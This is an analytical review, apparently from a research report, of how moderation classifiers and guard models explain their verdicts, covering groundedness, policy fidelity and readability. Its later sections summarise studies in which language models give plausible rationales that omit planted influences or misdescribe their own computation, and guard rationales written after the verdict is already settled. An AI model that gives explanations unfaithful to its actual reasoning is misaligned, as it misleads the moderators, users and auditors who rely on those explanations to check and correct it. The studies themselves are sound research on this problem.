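Here p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements and graded those cases again, kappa was 0.505 for the Italian explanations and 0.454 for the English ones.

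One reason for the disagreement may be that the scale combines support from the text with correct interpretation of it. In the guidelines' own example, a man complains that his wife dislikes being called a "sandwich making machine". An explanation that the text mentions a personal interaction and makes no generalisation about women gets a 0 because it misses the insult, although its first half is plainly true of the post. It might score higher under De Grazia and colleagues' definition, so groundedness scores from the two studies can't be compared.

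### The policy

A quotation proves that a post contains certain words but not that the words break a rule. To apply a written rule correctly, a rationale has to cite a rule that is in the policy, show that the content meets each of the rule's conditions, and deal with any exceptions. The label also has to follow from this reasoning, and the guard models described in *ConsisGuard* sometimes give labels that don't.

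Suppose the platform in the invented case prohibits calls to exclude people because of their nationality but allows users to quote such calls to criticise them. Explanation A would then have to show that the writer was making the call, not quoting someone else's. If the platform instead prohibited only threats of violence, A would have no rule to cite and the post should stay up, even though the post and the classifier would be the same.

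In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) built a small model around this dependence on the policy. CoPE receives a written policy and a text, and outputs 1 if the policy covers the text and 0 if it doesn't. One design goal is "fidelity", which they describe as faithful interpretation of the policy's plain meaning. This means faithfulness to a source, the policy, rather than to the model. They point out that large platforms mostly don't allow front-line moderators discretion, and so write policies as black-and-white codes that different people should apply in the same way.

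A model could score well on ordinary training data by learning what hate speech usually looks like and ignoring the policy. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on policies that contradict each other. They expanded a starting policy into as many as 15 to 25 versions, from permissive to strict, and labelled the same texts under each. A post might violate a policy that bans microaggressions but comply with one that bans only violent threats against a few listed groups, so the model can get both labels right only by using the policy.

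The method requires policies that give one clear answer. A rule against "offensive content about protected groups" fails because readers have to decide what is offensive. A better rule defines the prohibited violence and lists the groups. To find unclear passages, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy, then used an AI labelling tool to apply both versions to the same texts. They reviewed the mismatches by hand and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. They describe a clear policy as one that independent human readers would apply alike, but this procedure tests whether one AI tool applies two wordings alike, so people could still disagree about a policy that passed.

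CoPE reached an F1 score of 91 percent on hate speech texts and policies kept out of training, compared with 87 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. For harassment it reached only 73 percent. The hate speech result is good evidence that a small model can follow a written policy, but CoPE gives no rationale for its labels. A reviewer can check a label against the policy but has to work out the argument for it themselves. Chakrabarti and colleagues plan to train CoPE on case-by-case explanations.

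They also left out policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, as many rules against fraud do. A bank and a thief might send identical messages asking a customer to confirm an account, so the reviewer needs evidence from outside the text, such as a record of where the message was sent from.

### The record

The phishing detector built by Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, stores such evidence and checks its own explanations against it. It first applies simple rules to the sender's domain, the links and the wording. Each rule that fires adds one or two points, and five points are enough for a verdict of phishing. The detector also compares the email with known phishing emails and computes a risk score r:

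n = 0.65σ₁ + 0.35σ̄

r = max(n, 0.7n + 0.3p)

Here σ₁ is the similarity to the closest known phishing email, σ̄ is the average similarity to the three closest, and p is 0, 0.6 or 1 depending on whether the rules rate the email as benign, in need of review or phishing. The detector flags the email if r is above a threshold.

CyberCane stores the rules that fired, the similar emails, the risk score and any attack types the email matches. It asserts an attack type only if every condition for it holds. "Credential theft", for instance, requires a request for credentials and a sender's domain without a mail-server record. If at least half, but not all, of the conditions hold, CyberCane records the type as a suggestion and lists the missing ones.

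A language model then writes three to five short claims, each with a tag such as "URL", "urgency" or "similarity". The checker compares the claims with the stored evidence in four ways:

- A similarity value must match a retrieved email, or a summary of the retrieved values, to within 0.01. If the search retrieved nothing, the explanation may not cite any similarity.
- An attack type must be one that the system asserted, not just suggested.
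- A claim about the sender's authentication or the links must agree with the recorded rule results.
- A quoted phrase must appear in the email.

The checker labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. In evaluations, unverifiable claims count towards the total, so vague wording can't improve an explanation's score.

Hakim and colleagues trace one phishing email through the system. The sender's domain lacked three standard authentication records, which was enough for five points, and the risk score was 0.895. The checker supported four of the language model's five claims. The fifth was that the rules had reacted to the word "urgent". The word was in the subject line, but the urgency rule checks only the body. A reviewer checking the claim against the email alone would probably have accepted it. The record showed that the claim was false and that the rules ignore urgent language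 in subject lines.

To test the checker, Hakim and colleagues assembled 30 plausible but wrong explanations, including invented similarity values, attack types the system had not asserted and quotations missing from the email. An older checker that looked for keywords accepted all 5 of the invented similarity claims, presumably because they used the right vocabulary. The new checker rejected all 30 wrong explanations and accepted all 9 accurate ones. This result is limited because the keyword checker also rejected the other 25, and because the wrong explanations contain the kinds of error the new checker looks for. Still, it shows that an explanation can sound like a report of the evidence without matching it, and that comparing the actual values catches the mismatch.

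The human audit gave a worse result at first. One member of the research team checked 260 sentences from explanations of 60 emails against the stored evidence and labelled 69.2 percent supported and 28.8 percent contradicted. The lower end of the confidence interval for support was 61.5 percent, below the 80 percent minimum that Hakim and colleagues had set in advance for calling the explanations "largely grounded".

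Many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Of the 260 sentences, 213 restated a field of the stored evidence, such as a similarity value, so a program could check them. The check showed that 212 were true, yet the annotator had marked 60 of these as contradicted. Most of those 60 were statements that a record was present. With the program's results in place of the annotator's labels for the 213 sentences, 92.7 percent of all 260 sentences were supported and 6.2 percent were contradicted.

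The correction is convincing because whether a record exists is a matter of fact, although any correction made after an unfavourable result deserves some suspicion. But the high score comes mainly from sentences that copy the evidence. Of the 47 sentences that required judgement, the evidence supported only 61.7 percent, and most of the contradictions were in claims about urgency and attack types.

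The comparison with a court assumes that third parties can check the reasons they receive, so the annotator's mistakes matter here too. The annotator was on the team that built the system and worked with written guidelines, a tutorial and the evidence on screen, yet got more than a quarter of the mechanical checks wrong. A moderator in a hurry could well do worse. Where the evidence has definite fields, it makes sense for a program to check claims about them and leave people the claims that need judgement.

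### From the text to the attribution, and from there to the model

The stored evidence can include attributions, which are meant to record what influenced the score. An explanation based on them can be both grounded and faithful, but only if the text matches the recorded attributions and the attributions are true of the model.

*NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that shows the difference. The detector computes 22 features of a text, including average word length, the share of words that occur only once, several measures of how predictable each sentence is, and the score of a separate neural detector. A model made of many decision trees combines these features into a probability that AI wrote the text. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, then calculates how far each feature pushed the result towards "AI" or "human".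 The language model Gemma 4 31B turns the strongest contributions into a short explanation.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues generated 500 such explanations and had two language models check them against the TreeSHAP evidence. An explanation passed if it gave the right direction and value for each feature, had a summary consistent with the prediction, added no unsupported claims and did not claim to know who really wrote the text. A smaller Gemma model passed 98.6 percent. The other judge, a Qwen model, returned only 454 usable judgements and passed 94.5 percent of those. The researchers call this property faithfulness, but specify that they mean faithfulness to the supplied evidence.

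The judges agreed on 93.8 percent of the explanations that both had judged, but kappa was only 0.103 because both passed nearly everything and would have agreed about 93 percent of the time by chance. The figures reported by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues imply that Qwen rejected 25 explanations and that Gemma rejected only about two of those. The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that most of the explanations match the attributions, but a developer could not rely on either judge to find the ones that don't. Gemma may be too lenient towards text from a model of its own family. Qwen may be too strict, since it found errors of direction in 4.6 percent of explanations while a simple program found none, although the program may have missed errors in the wording.

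All of these checks compare the text with the attribution, and none tests whether the attribution is true of the model. The closest evidence is that the TreeSHAP contributions sum to the detector's output before its conversion to a probability, with an average error of about three millionths. This confirms that the contributions have the right total, but not that each feature has the right share. For example, if two features together add 2.0 to the output, their shares could be 1.5 and 0.5 or 0.5 and 1.5, and an explanation could match either.

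The website has a panel that comes closer to a test but stops short of one. A user can select features and see the output without their contributions:

ℓ′ = ℓ − Σφᵢ

Here ℓ is the original output and the φᵢ are the contributions of the selected features. The result appears next to a warning that it does not predict what the detector would do without those features. The panel only subtracts recorded numbers and doesn't rerun the detector, so if an attribution were wrong, the adjusted output would be wrong too.

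A correct attribution can still point to a feature that is itself a black box. The neural detector's score is, on average, the second most influential of the 22 features. An explanation that names this score as the main reason may be accurate, but the user learns only that one detector classified the text as AI-written because another did. The neural detector gives 27.6 percent of the human texts in the dataset a score of at least 0.5.

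AI-text detection is also the case that fits the comparison with a court least well. A moderator can find a phrase in a post and then find the rule against it, but no rule forbids a high average word length. A student accused of using AI could confirm that the explanation gave the essay's average word length correctly and that this length raised the score, but neither fact would show that AI wrote the essay. The detector wrongly classified 71 of 1,340 human texts in its test set as AI-written, and explanations for those verdicts could meet all the judges' criteria.

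### A good reason that was not the cause

The main objection to putting groundedness first is that a grounded reason may not be the one that produced the label. In CyberCane, a supported claim about similarity reports a number that entered the risk formula, but a supported quotation only has to appear in the email, whether or not it affected the score. An attack type can't have affected the verdict, because the system doesn't use attack types to reach it. The checker marks all three kinds of claim the same way.

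Hakim and colleagues can reply that CyberCane reaches its verdict before the language model writes anything, so a false explanation can't alter the label. This is an advantage over a model that writes its reasons first and bases its verdict on them, where an invented fact could lead to a wrong label. But this order protects only the automatic verdict. A misleading explanation can still affect an appeal if the moderator reads it before deciding, and An and colleagues argue that even a well-grounded scam warning can mislead its reader.

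A defender of groundedness could answer that the moderator's job is to make a fresh decision, so the removal is correct if the quoted phrase is in the post and breaks the rule, whatever made the software flag the post. This is persuasive for a single removal, just as an appeal court doesn't usually overturn a sound judgment because the judge had a hunch.

The answer works less well for many decisions taken together. The invented classifier reacts to one nationality, so it may flag "should go back where they came from" when the post is about that group and miss the same sentence about another. Every removal would have a quotation and a rule to support it, and every appeal would rightly fail, but the platform would be enforcing its rule only for some groups. Checking each explanation against the post and the policy would not reveal this pattern. The platform would have to compare its decisions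 across groups or obtain a faithful explanation such as B.

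## The case for judging explanations by their readers

The case for putting the reader first is that an explanation exists to let someone understand a decision and respond to it. An explanation that its reader can't follow or act on therefore fails, even if it is accurate. Explanation C in the invented hate speech case, the list of forty correct weights, is both faithful and grounded. But the person who wrote the post would not learn from it what the problem was or what to say in an appeal, and a busy moderator would probably skip it.

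An explanation can also be easy to read but useless. One person interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) had heard from TikTok creators that the appeal form no longer asks why they are appealing. The notice mentions only a violation of the Community Guidelines, so users are "not being told what the problem is". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites a similar finding that most of the reasons platforms submit to the EU's database of moderation decisions mention only a violation of the terms and conditions.

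### Explanations to act on

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) apply this view to the self-explanations of language models. They consider these explanations highly plausible and "questionably faithful", but potentially very actionable, meaning they could help people make better-informed decisions and act effectively.

Part of their argument is that researchers can't yet measure the faithfulness of self-explanations well. Tests of faithfulness rely on the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of them holds for language models:

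- The model assumption links identical predictions to identical reasoning. But a language model can give different answers, and different explanations, when someone runs it twice on the same input.
- The prediction assumption links similar decisions on similar inputs to similar reasoning. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so two inputs that look the same to a person may not be similar for the model. Even asking for an explanation can make the answers worse.
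- The linearity assumption justifies deleting words to see what mattered. But a language model may rely on its own knowledge instead of the input. Some models still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. Deletions can also make a text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

These are good reasons to test more carefully, but they don't show that the tests are useless. Researchers can address the first two problems by repeating each test and measuring how much the answers vary when nothing relevant has changed, which is close to what Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend. In the third case, as they acknowledge, an unchanged answer can be informative. If a model names "terrible" as its reason for a negative label and keeps the label when the word is removed, its explanation may well be wrong. The first objection also hardly applies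 to an ordinary classifier that gives the same post the same score every time.

The other part of the argument is that faithfulness would not be enough even if researchers could measure it, because a faithful explanation can be too technical or not relevant enough to the reader's task. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest three uses for self-explanations: putting the output of technical methods into ordinary language, giving a human decision-maker arguments to weigh, or setting out competing views of a disputed case. The last use would suit hate speech, since people often label the same post differently and for different reasons. A moderator could read the best case for leaving a post up next to the best case for removing it.

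Herrewijnen and colleagues do not want actionability to replace faithfulness, and they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". But they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments instead of faithful accounts of the model's reasoning, and an argument can be sound regardless of what caused the decision. The two positions are hard to reconcile as general rules, but each fits some actions. A moderator can safely use explanation A because they can check it against the post and the policy, but an engineer who relied on it to repair the classifier would work on the wrong problem.

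*From Plausible to Actionable* is an opinion paper with no experiment of its own. It proposes comparing people's decisions with and without explanations, including their accuracy, their speed and how often they wrongly override the system.

### Surface difficulty

"Readability" can mean how difficult the words and sentences are. The most common measure of this is Flesch Reading Ease:

FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

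A higher score means the text is easier to read. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov, 2025) matches scores above 80 to sixth grade (ages 11 to 12), 60 to 80 to middle school, 40 to 60 to high school, and below 40 to college.

Explanation A could go to the person who wrote the post in plain language:

> We took down your post. You wrote that people from one country "should go back where they came from". Our rules ban calls to exclude people because of their nationality.

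Or a lawyer could write it:

> The platform has restricted this post because it says a national group "should go back where they came from". The rules prohibit calls to exclude people because of their nationality.

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 3 | 39 | 206.835 − 10.15 − 109.98 = 86.7 |
| Legalistic | 32 | 1 | 63 | 206.835 − 32.48 − 166.56 = 7.8 |

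The two versions contain nearly the same information, but the plain one is at a sixth-grade reading level and the legalistic one is far into the college range. Longer words account for about 57 points of the difference and the longer sentence for about 22.

The formula is useful for catching notices like the second one, but it measures only length. If a typing error changed "ban" to "back" in the plain version, the notice would state the opposite of the rule and still score 86.7. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score either. Syllable counts are also a poor guide to which words people know. "Nationality" has five syllables and most adults understand it, while "logit", a statistician's term for a transformed probability, has only two.

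### Asking for an easier explanation

A platform could simply ask a language model to write for a less educated reader. Hsu and colleagues tested this with four fairly small open models on three tasks: checking health claims, detecting hateful or abusive posts, and deciding how two sentences relate logically. The models gave a label and a three-sentence explanation for a student in college, high school, middle school or sixth grade. These levels stood for target Flesch scores of 30, 50, 70 and 90. On posts from HateXplain, the dataset with human highlights, the average scores were:

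| Model | College (30) | High school (50) | Middle school (70) | Sixth grade (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-0.2 | 48.1 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 62.1 |
| Mixtral-0.1 | 44.8 | 47.2 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 50.7 | 54.9 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3 | 49.1 | 51.5 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

The explanations generally became easier to read, but by much less than requested. The targets spanned 60 points, while the models' averages moved by 8 to 19. No model's average went above 80 or below 40 on any dataset, so a request for sixth-grade language usually produced text at middle-school or high-school level. Newer models may follow the instruction better, and a platform can easily check this by running the formula on its own notices.

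Simpler explanations scored slightly worse with an automatic grader, a version of Llama-2 that lists errors and deducts points for each. It found errors in 648 of Mistral's roughly 1,900 HateXplain explanations at college level and in 822 at sixth-grade level, though the average deduction for a faulty explanation hardly changed. Such graders tend to favour longer texts, which may explain part of the difference.

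Five people with a background in computational linguistics or machine learning also rated 200 of the HateXplain explanations. Average coherence was between 2.94 and 3.03 out of 4 at every requested reading level, and average informativeness was between 2.80 and 2.94. These ratings are weak evidence for Hsu and colleagues' conclusion that readers prefer explanations at about high-school level. The differences are tiny, the raters hardly agreed with one another, and of the two models rated, Mistral did best when writing for middle school and Llama-3 when writing for college. The raters identified the requested level 23.7 percent of the time, slightly less than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four levels. A safer conclusion is that asking for simpler language did little harm to the ratings, perhaps because the raters noticed little change.

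Asking for a simpler explanation may also affect the label. Hsu and colleagues describe the labels as consistent across reading levels, and on HateXplain accuracy barely changed. But on the other set of abusive posts, three of the four models were 4 to 5 percentage points less accurate when they wrote for sixth graders than for college readers. Two of those three often failed to follow the required format, and Hsu and colleagues excluded those answers, so the drop is uncertain. A platform can avoid the risk by settling the label before asking for the explanation.

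Some of the explanations were false in ways that no readability formula could detect. OpenChat justified the label "offensive" by citing the words "idiot" and "broken in your head", neither of which was in the post. Mixtral's explanation reversed the position of a post that supported democracy in Hong Kong.

### Following the reasoning

"Readability" can also mean how easily a reader can follow the reasoning. A notice in short, common words is still hard to follow if it never connects the quoted phrase to the rule. The rubric in *FaithLens*, a model that checks whether a document supports a claim, uses this sense. Under it, the LLM judge must look "beyond sentence fluency" and assess whether the user could correctly understand the reason for the verdict.

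Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, use a narrower definition for their detector of hateful memes. They count an explanation as readable if it is fluent, grammatical and clearly structured. Separate scores cover whether it is informative, whether it is sound and whether it is persuasive. Three graduate students gave these average ratings, out of 5, to a general-purpose model before and after training for the task:

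| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4.47 | 4.79 |
| Informativeness | 2.35 | 3.94 |
| Soundness | 2.14 | 3.67 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.39 | 4.06 |

Before training, the model's explanations were well written but poorly reasoned. Readability in the narrow sense of fluency hardly separates good explanations from bad ones, because a modern language model scores near the maximum whatever it is explaining. Averaging readability with the other scores would be a mistake because the fluency would partly hide the unsound reasoning.

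Scoring explanations for persuasiveness is riskier. It did no harm in this study because all the memes with human reference explanations were hateful, so a convincing explanation of that label supported the correct answer. But a platform's classifier also flags harmless posts, and a platform that used the same rubric to choose its system would favour the one whose explanations made its mistakes most convincing. Instead of persuasiveness, the *FaithLens* rubric scores helpfulness, which covers whether the reader could act on the checked claim, adapt it or reconsider it. That is closer to what a reader needs. However, the judge graded only explanations of correct verdicts, so its scores don't show how readable or helpful the explanations are when the model is wrong, which is when someone most needs to appeal.

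Readability scores also depend on the judge. GPT-4.1 gave its own explanations 99.8 out of 100, while GPT-5-mini gave them 95.3. *FaithLens* attributes the difference to GPT-4.1's preference for its own writing. But GPT-5-mini also scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations 5 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, so GPT-5-mini may simply be a stricter judge.

*FaithLens* also tests explanations without using ratings. During training, an explanation earns a reward if a weak language model reaches the correct verdict after reading it with the document and the claim. Without this reward, the judge's average score for helpfulness fell from 93.4 to 85.6 and for readability from 92.4 to 88.5. When a much stronger model was the reader, the average score across readability, helpfulness and informativeness fell from 90.4 to 86.5, perhaps because a strong model can ignore a bad explanation and work out the answer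 itself. Similarly, if a platform tests its notices on its own policy staff, they may understand a bad notice because they already know the rule.

An explanation can be more helpful without being easier to read. When three students compared explanations from *FaithLens* and GPT-4o on 120 examples, they found *FaithLens* more helpful in 43 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 13 percent. On readability, most comparisons were ties, and GPT-4o won slightly more of the rest than *FaithLens* did.

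### A moderator, a user and an auditor

Suppose the platform sends the invented post to a moderator, who removes it. The person who wrote it receives a notice, and months later an auditor examines the system for a regulator. All three need an explanation, but for different decisions.

The moderator has to decide whether the post breaks a rule, usually in very little time. A useful explanation points to what needs checking and warns about the classifier's weakness:

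> The post scores 0.91 against a threshold of 0.5. The word for the nationality raised the score most, and without it the post scores 0.22. Naming a nationality doesn't break any rule. A reviewer would need to check whether "should go back where they came from" is the writer's own view or a quotation that the writer criticises.

The user has to decide whether to appeal, and what to write differently next time:

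> Our software flagged your post, and a moderator removed it. You wrote that people from one country "should go back where they came from". Our rules ban calls to exclude people because of their nationality. If you were quoting someone to criticise them, you can tell us in an appeal, and another moderator will read your post.

The last two sentences matter as much as the reason, because EU law requires platforms to include "clear and user-friendly information" about redress, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes. More detail would not necessarily help. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of how users behave after a removal, links longer and more elaborate messages to more resistance, especially when the content was harmful or illegal. Messages that explained their reasoning were associated with less resistance for formatting violations but more for account problems. The study suggests that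 giving reasons works only where the rule is clear and the user can correct the mistake.

The notice does not mention that the classifier reacted mainly to the nationality. The omission is defensible because a moderator read the post and removed it for the phrase. If the removal had been automatic, the same notice would mislead the user about the cause, as explanation A does.

The auditor has to decide whether the system works properly and treats groups equally, so the explanation needs technical detail and figures for other posts:

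> Version 3 of the classifier, under version 12 of the policy, scored the post 0.91 against a threshold of 0.5. The score was 0.22 without the nationality word, 0.88 on that word alone, and 0.85 without the quoted phrase. A moderator removed the post under the rule on exclusion. Moderators removed 310 of the 1,240 flagged posts naming this nationality, and 300 of the 400 flagged posts naming any other nationality.

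In these invented figures, moderators agreed with the classifier on 75 percent of flagged posts about other nationalities but only 25 percent of those about this one. An auditor would immediately see that something was wrong. The user could do little with the figures, and the moderator does not need most of them to judge one post.

The three versions are compatible because they come from the same record. If a language model read the post and wrote each version separately, they could contradict one another. Herrewijnen and colleagues favour using language models to adapt explanations to their readers, but warn that a model can leave out causes or invent them when it rewrites technical results. They recommend fixed output formats and a separate verification step.

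### Fluency and unearned belief

The obvious objection to relying on readers' judgements is that people may believe an explanation because it reads well. Raters in the study by Hsu and colleagues agreed with the model's label for 78.3 percent of the explanations, although the two models had labelled only about half of the HateXplain test posts correctly. This does not prove that the explanations led anyone to accept a wrong label, because the 200 sampled posts may have been easier than average and people often disagree about hate speech labels. But the gap is large enough to be worrying. Explanations in difficult language can also mislead, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms can make flawed reasoning more convincing to readers who lack the expertise to judge it.

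The reply is that errors also go unnoticed when nobody can read the explanation, as the classifier's fault could among the forty numbers in explanation C. Readers of a clear explanation also know what to check. A user can easily refute explanation D's false claim of a violent threat, but the same claim worded like the legalistic notice would be harder to refute, because the user would first have to work out what it meant.

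This reply is convincing for claims that readers can check. The user can compare a quotation with the post and the post with the rule. But neither the user nor the moderator can check which word raised the score, and plain language makes a false claim about this easier to believe but no easier to refute. Someone with access to the classifier has to test such a claim before the platform sends it.

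## Does a generated rationale reflect how the verdict was reached?

A prose rationale such as "The post calls for the exclusion of a national group" is harder to test by erasure than highlighted words are, because it describes an idea without specifying which words to delete. The language model may also have written the rationale before or after the verdict, or may not have made the verdict at all.

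### How a rationale comes apart from its verdict

The gap between a rationale and the actual basis for a verdict is easiest to see when one system decides and another writes the explanation. In the scam pipeline built by An and colleagues, GPT-5.2 receives only ten words to explain the score, so any other influence on the score can appear in the warning only by chance. A model that is given the label will also justify a wrong one. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a hate speech system that generates explanations with either Claude or Llama models. Annotators rated explanations of wrong labels lower for content, but those explanations could still be acceptably fluent.

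Some guard models write a rationale only on request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-GUARD, which decides without written reasoning and reconstructs the reasoning afterwards. The reconstructions closely resemble what its teacher, a guard that reasons in text, writes about the same prompt, with a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89. But LR-GUARD reached its verdict without that text, so the resemblance is not evidence that the text describes how it decided.

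A guard that writes its reasons before the verdict usually learned to do so from reasons written by people or other models. The workers who highlighted words for HateXplain were explaining their own judgement, so a classifier trained on their highlights learns which words people would point to, whether or not those words affect its own score. When the reasons come from other models, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) point out in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that developers often give a larger "teacher" model the prompt and the correct label and ask it to justify that label. The guard then learns to imitate reasoning that started from the answer.

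Islam and colleagues tried to avoid this with their own guard, ARBITER, which writes the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. For the training examples, the base model writes these texts without seeing the label, but the "winner" that follows them is taken from the label. If the comparison favours the wrong side, the example trains the guard to output a verdict that contradicts its own comparison. Another part of the training pushes the comparison towards the correct side, which may reduce this problem.

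A model may also have no access to its own procedure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their method, circuit tracing, approximates the model with components that are easier to interpret and follows how these influence one another. One pathway estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

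The answer was correct and a teacher would accept the explanation, but the explanation didn't match the computation that the researchers had traced. This is probably because the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions and learned to add separately, by predicting correct sums. The result comes from one model on a simple task, and the tracing is approximate. Still, nothing about moderation suggests that a model would have better access to its own procedure there. Herrewijnen and colleagues also consider it unlikely that self-explanations reflect genuine introspection.

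### Planted influences

Researchers first demonstrated the problem by planting an influence in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentioned it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. They either made (A) the correct answer to every sample question or suggested an answer in the prompt. Such influences lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent across 13 tasks, but the models' step-by-step explanations gave substantive reasons for the wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the influence.

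In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied on their reasoning heavily in some tasks and barely in others. On most tasks, larger models relied on it less.

Later models are trained to reason at length in text, but their reasoning still omits some of what influenced their answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) collects recent figures. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave such models hints and found that the rate at which their written reasoning disclosed using a hint was often below 20 percent. Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, reported faithfulness between 39.7 and 89.9 percent, and found that training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Another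 cited study found that rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. This matters for guards because their developers care most about correct labels.

### A verdict settled in advance

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Dongbin Na tested whether a guard's written reasoning contributes to its verdict. Na trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B on the same 127,465 examples, each with verdicts and written reasoning, using the same schedule. One copy was trained to write the reasoning before the verdict, and the other to output only the verdict. Na repeated both with three random seeds. On public moderation benchmarks, the average F1 score was 81.35 with the reasoning and 81.42 without it.

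Na had a reasoning guard write several rationales for the same input and took a majority vote over the resulting verdicts, which changed the verdict on only 5.08 percent of inputs. Na also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to recognise the verdict at the moment the guard gives it. At the beginning of the rationale, the probe's confidence that the content was harmful was already about 0.67, the same as at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is fixed before it writes the rationale, which merely justifies that verdict.

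The conclusion is plausible, but each result has another explanation. The equal F1 scores show that the model doesn't need a rationale to do well on these benchmarks, but not what the rationale does when the model writes one, since two guards can reach their verdicts differently and still have the same score.

Good reasoning would also produce stable verdicts. If a post plainly threatens someone, the rationale will be about a threat every time, and a guard that relied entirely on its rationale would give the same verdict every time. A majority vote also hides some disagreement, because the majority stays the same even if four rationales in ten lead to the other verdict. Na's claim concerns the verdict the guard would have given before reasoning, which resampling does not measure. A more direct test would be to make the guard answer immediately and compare that answer with its verdict after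 reasoning.

The probe result is a correlation. The guard has processed the whole input before it starts its rationale, so the probe may be detecting something that tends to accompany harmful content, such as a violent topic, whether or not the guard uses it to reach its verdict. If 0.67 is an average over many inputs, it could also stay flat while confidence rises on some and falls on others.

The controlled comparison used a model with only 1.24 billion parameters. Na also tested a published reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters. It did no better than a small label-only classifier, but the two differ in more than their reasoning. Islam and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with three training sets and three test sets. With ordinary training, adding a simple written rationale lowered the F1 score in all nine combinations, which supports Na's result. ARBITER, which uses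 two opposing cases, beat the label-only guard in eight of the nine. However, ARBITER's training also gives more weight to the label, and the comparison includes no label-only guard trained that way, so the improvement could come from the reasoning, the weighting or both.

Whether a model settles its answer early may depend on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly test recall, a probe could read the final answer from the model's internal state long before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard science questions that require several steps, the study found signs of genuine reasoning. Backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large change. Stopping generation once the probe was confident reduced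 the number of tokens by up to 80 percent on the easy questions and up to 30 percent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

If guards behave in the same way, the rationale may contribute little to the verdict on a post full of slurs but more to the verdict on a doubtful post. This would help moderators, who mainly need rationales for doubtful posts. It would also explain Na's results if most of the benchmark questions are easy, and Na suggests that the benchmarks may not be hard enough for reasoning to help.

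Na proposes using a fast guard without reasoning and adding a rationale only when someone requests an audit trail. That makes sense for cost and accuracy, but the rationale would come from a process that played no part in the decision. A platform should therefore present it as a justification of the verdict, not as a report of how it was reached.

### Editing the rationale

An experimenter can learn more by changing the rationale and keeping the content the same. Suppose a guard reads the invented post about a nationality and writes that its author is calling for a group to be excluded. Before the guard gives its verdict, the experimenter replaces that rationale with one saying that the author quotes the sentence to criticise it. If the verdict changes to "safe", it depended on the rationale.

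If the verdict stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. The rationale may have had no effect, or the post, which contains no sign of criticism, may have outweighed it. The test therefore works best on ambiguous posts, where both readings are reasonable. The experimenter also needs a control that rewords the rationale without changing its meaning, because an unstable guard may change its verdict even then.

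*Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a detector of AI-edited photos. One version of the detector writes a few claims about the photo, with boxes around suspicious regions, and then gives its verdict. When the researchers gave it the reasoning for another photo, its verdict followed that reasoning every time. The rationale therefore fully determined the verdict, which is the opposite of what Na found.

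Yet the detector barely beat chance at separating edited from authentic photos. Its AUC was 53.1, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A version that gave the verdict and the boxes without the reasoning reached 93.1. In the training examples, the reasoning cited a box for every edited photo and never for an authentic one. The detector learned this pattern, and when its first claim cited a box, it went on to answer "edited" 96.5 percent of the time. But its first claim cited a box for only 19.8 percent of the photos that were actually edited.

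A rationale can control the verdict and still be a poor guide to the content. When Nguyen and colleagues painted over the region that the detector had cited, 76.6 percent of its correct "edited" verdicts reversed, compared with 36.9 percent when they painted over a random region of the same shape. For authentic photos that the detector had wrongly called edited, the figures were 67.6 and 36.6 percent. The detector relied on the regions it cited even when nothing in the photo had been edited, so its explanations of these wrong verdicts were still fairly faithful to the model.

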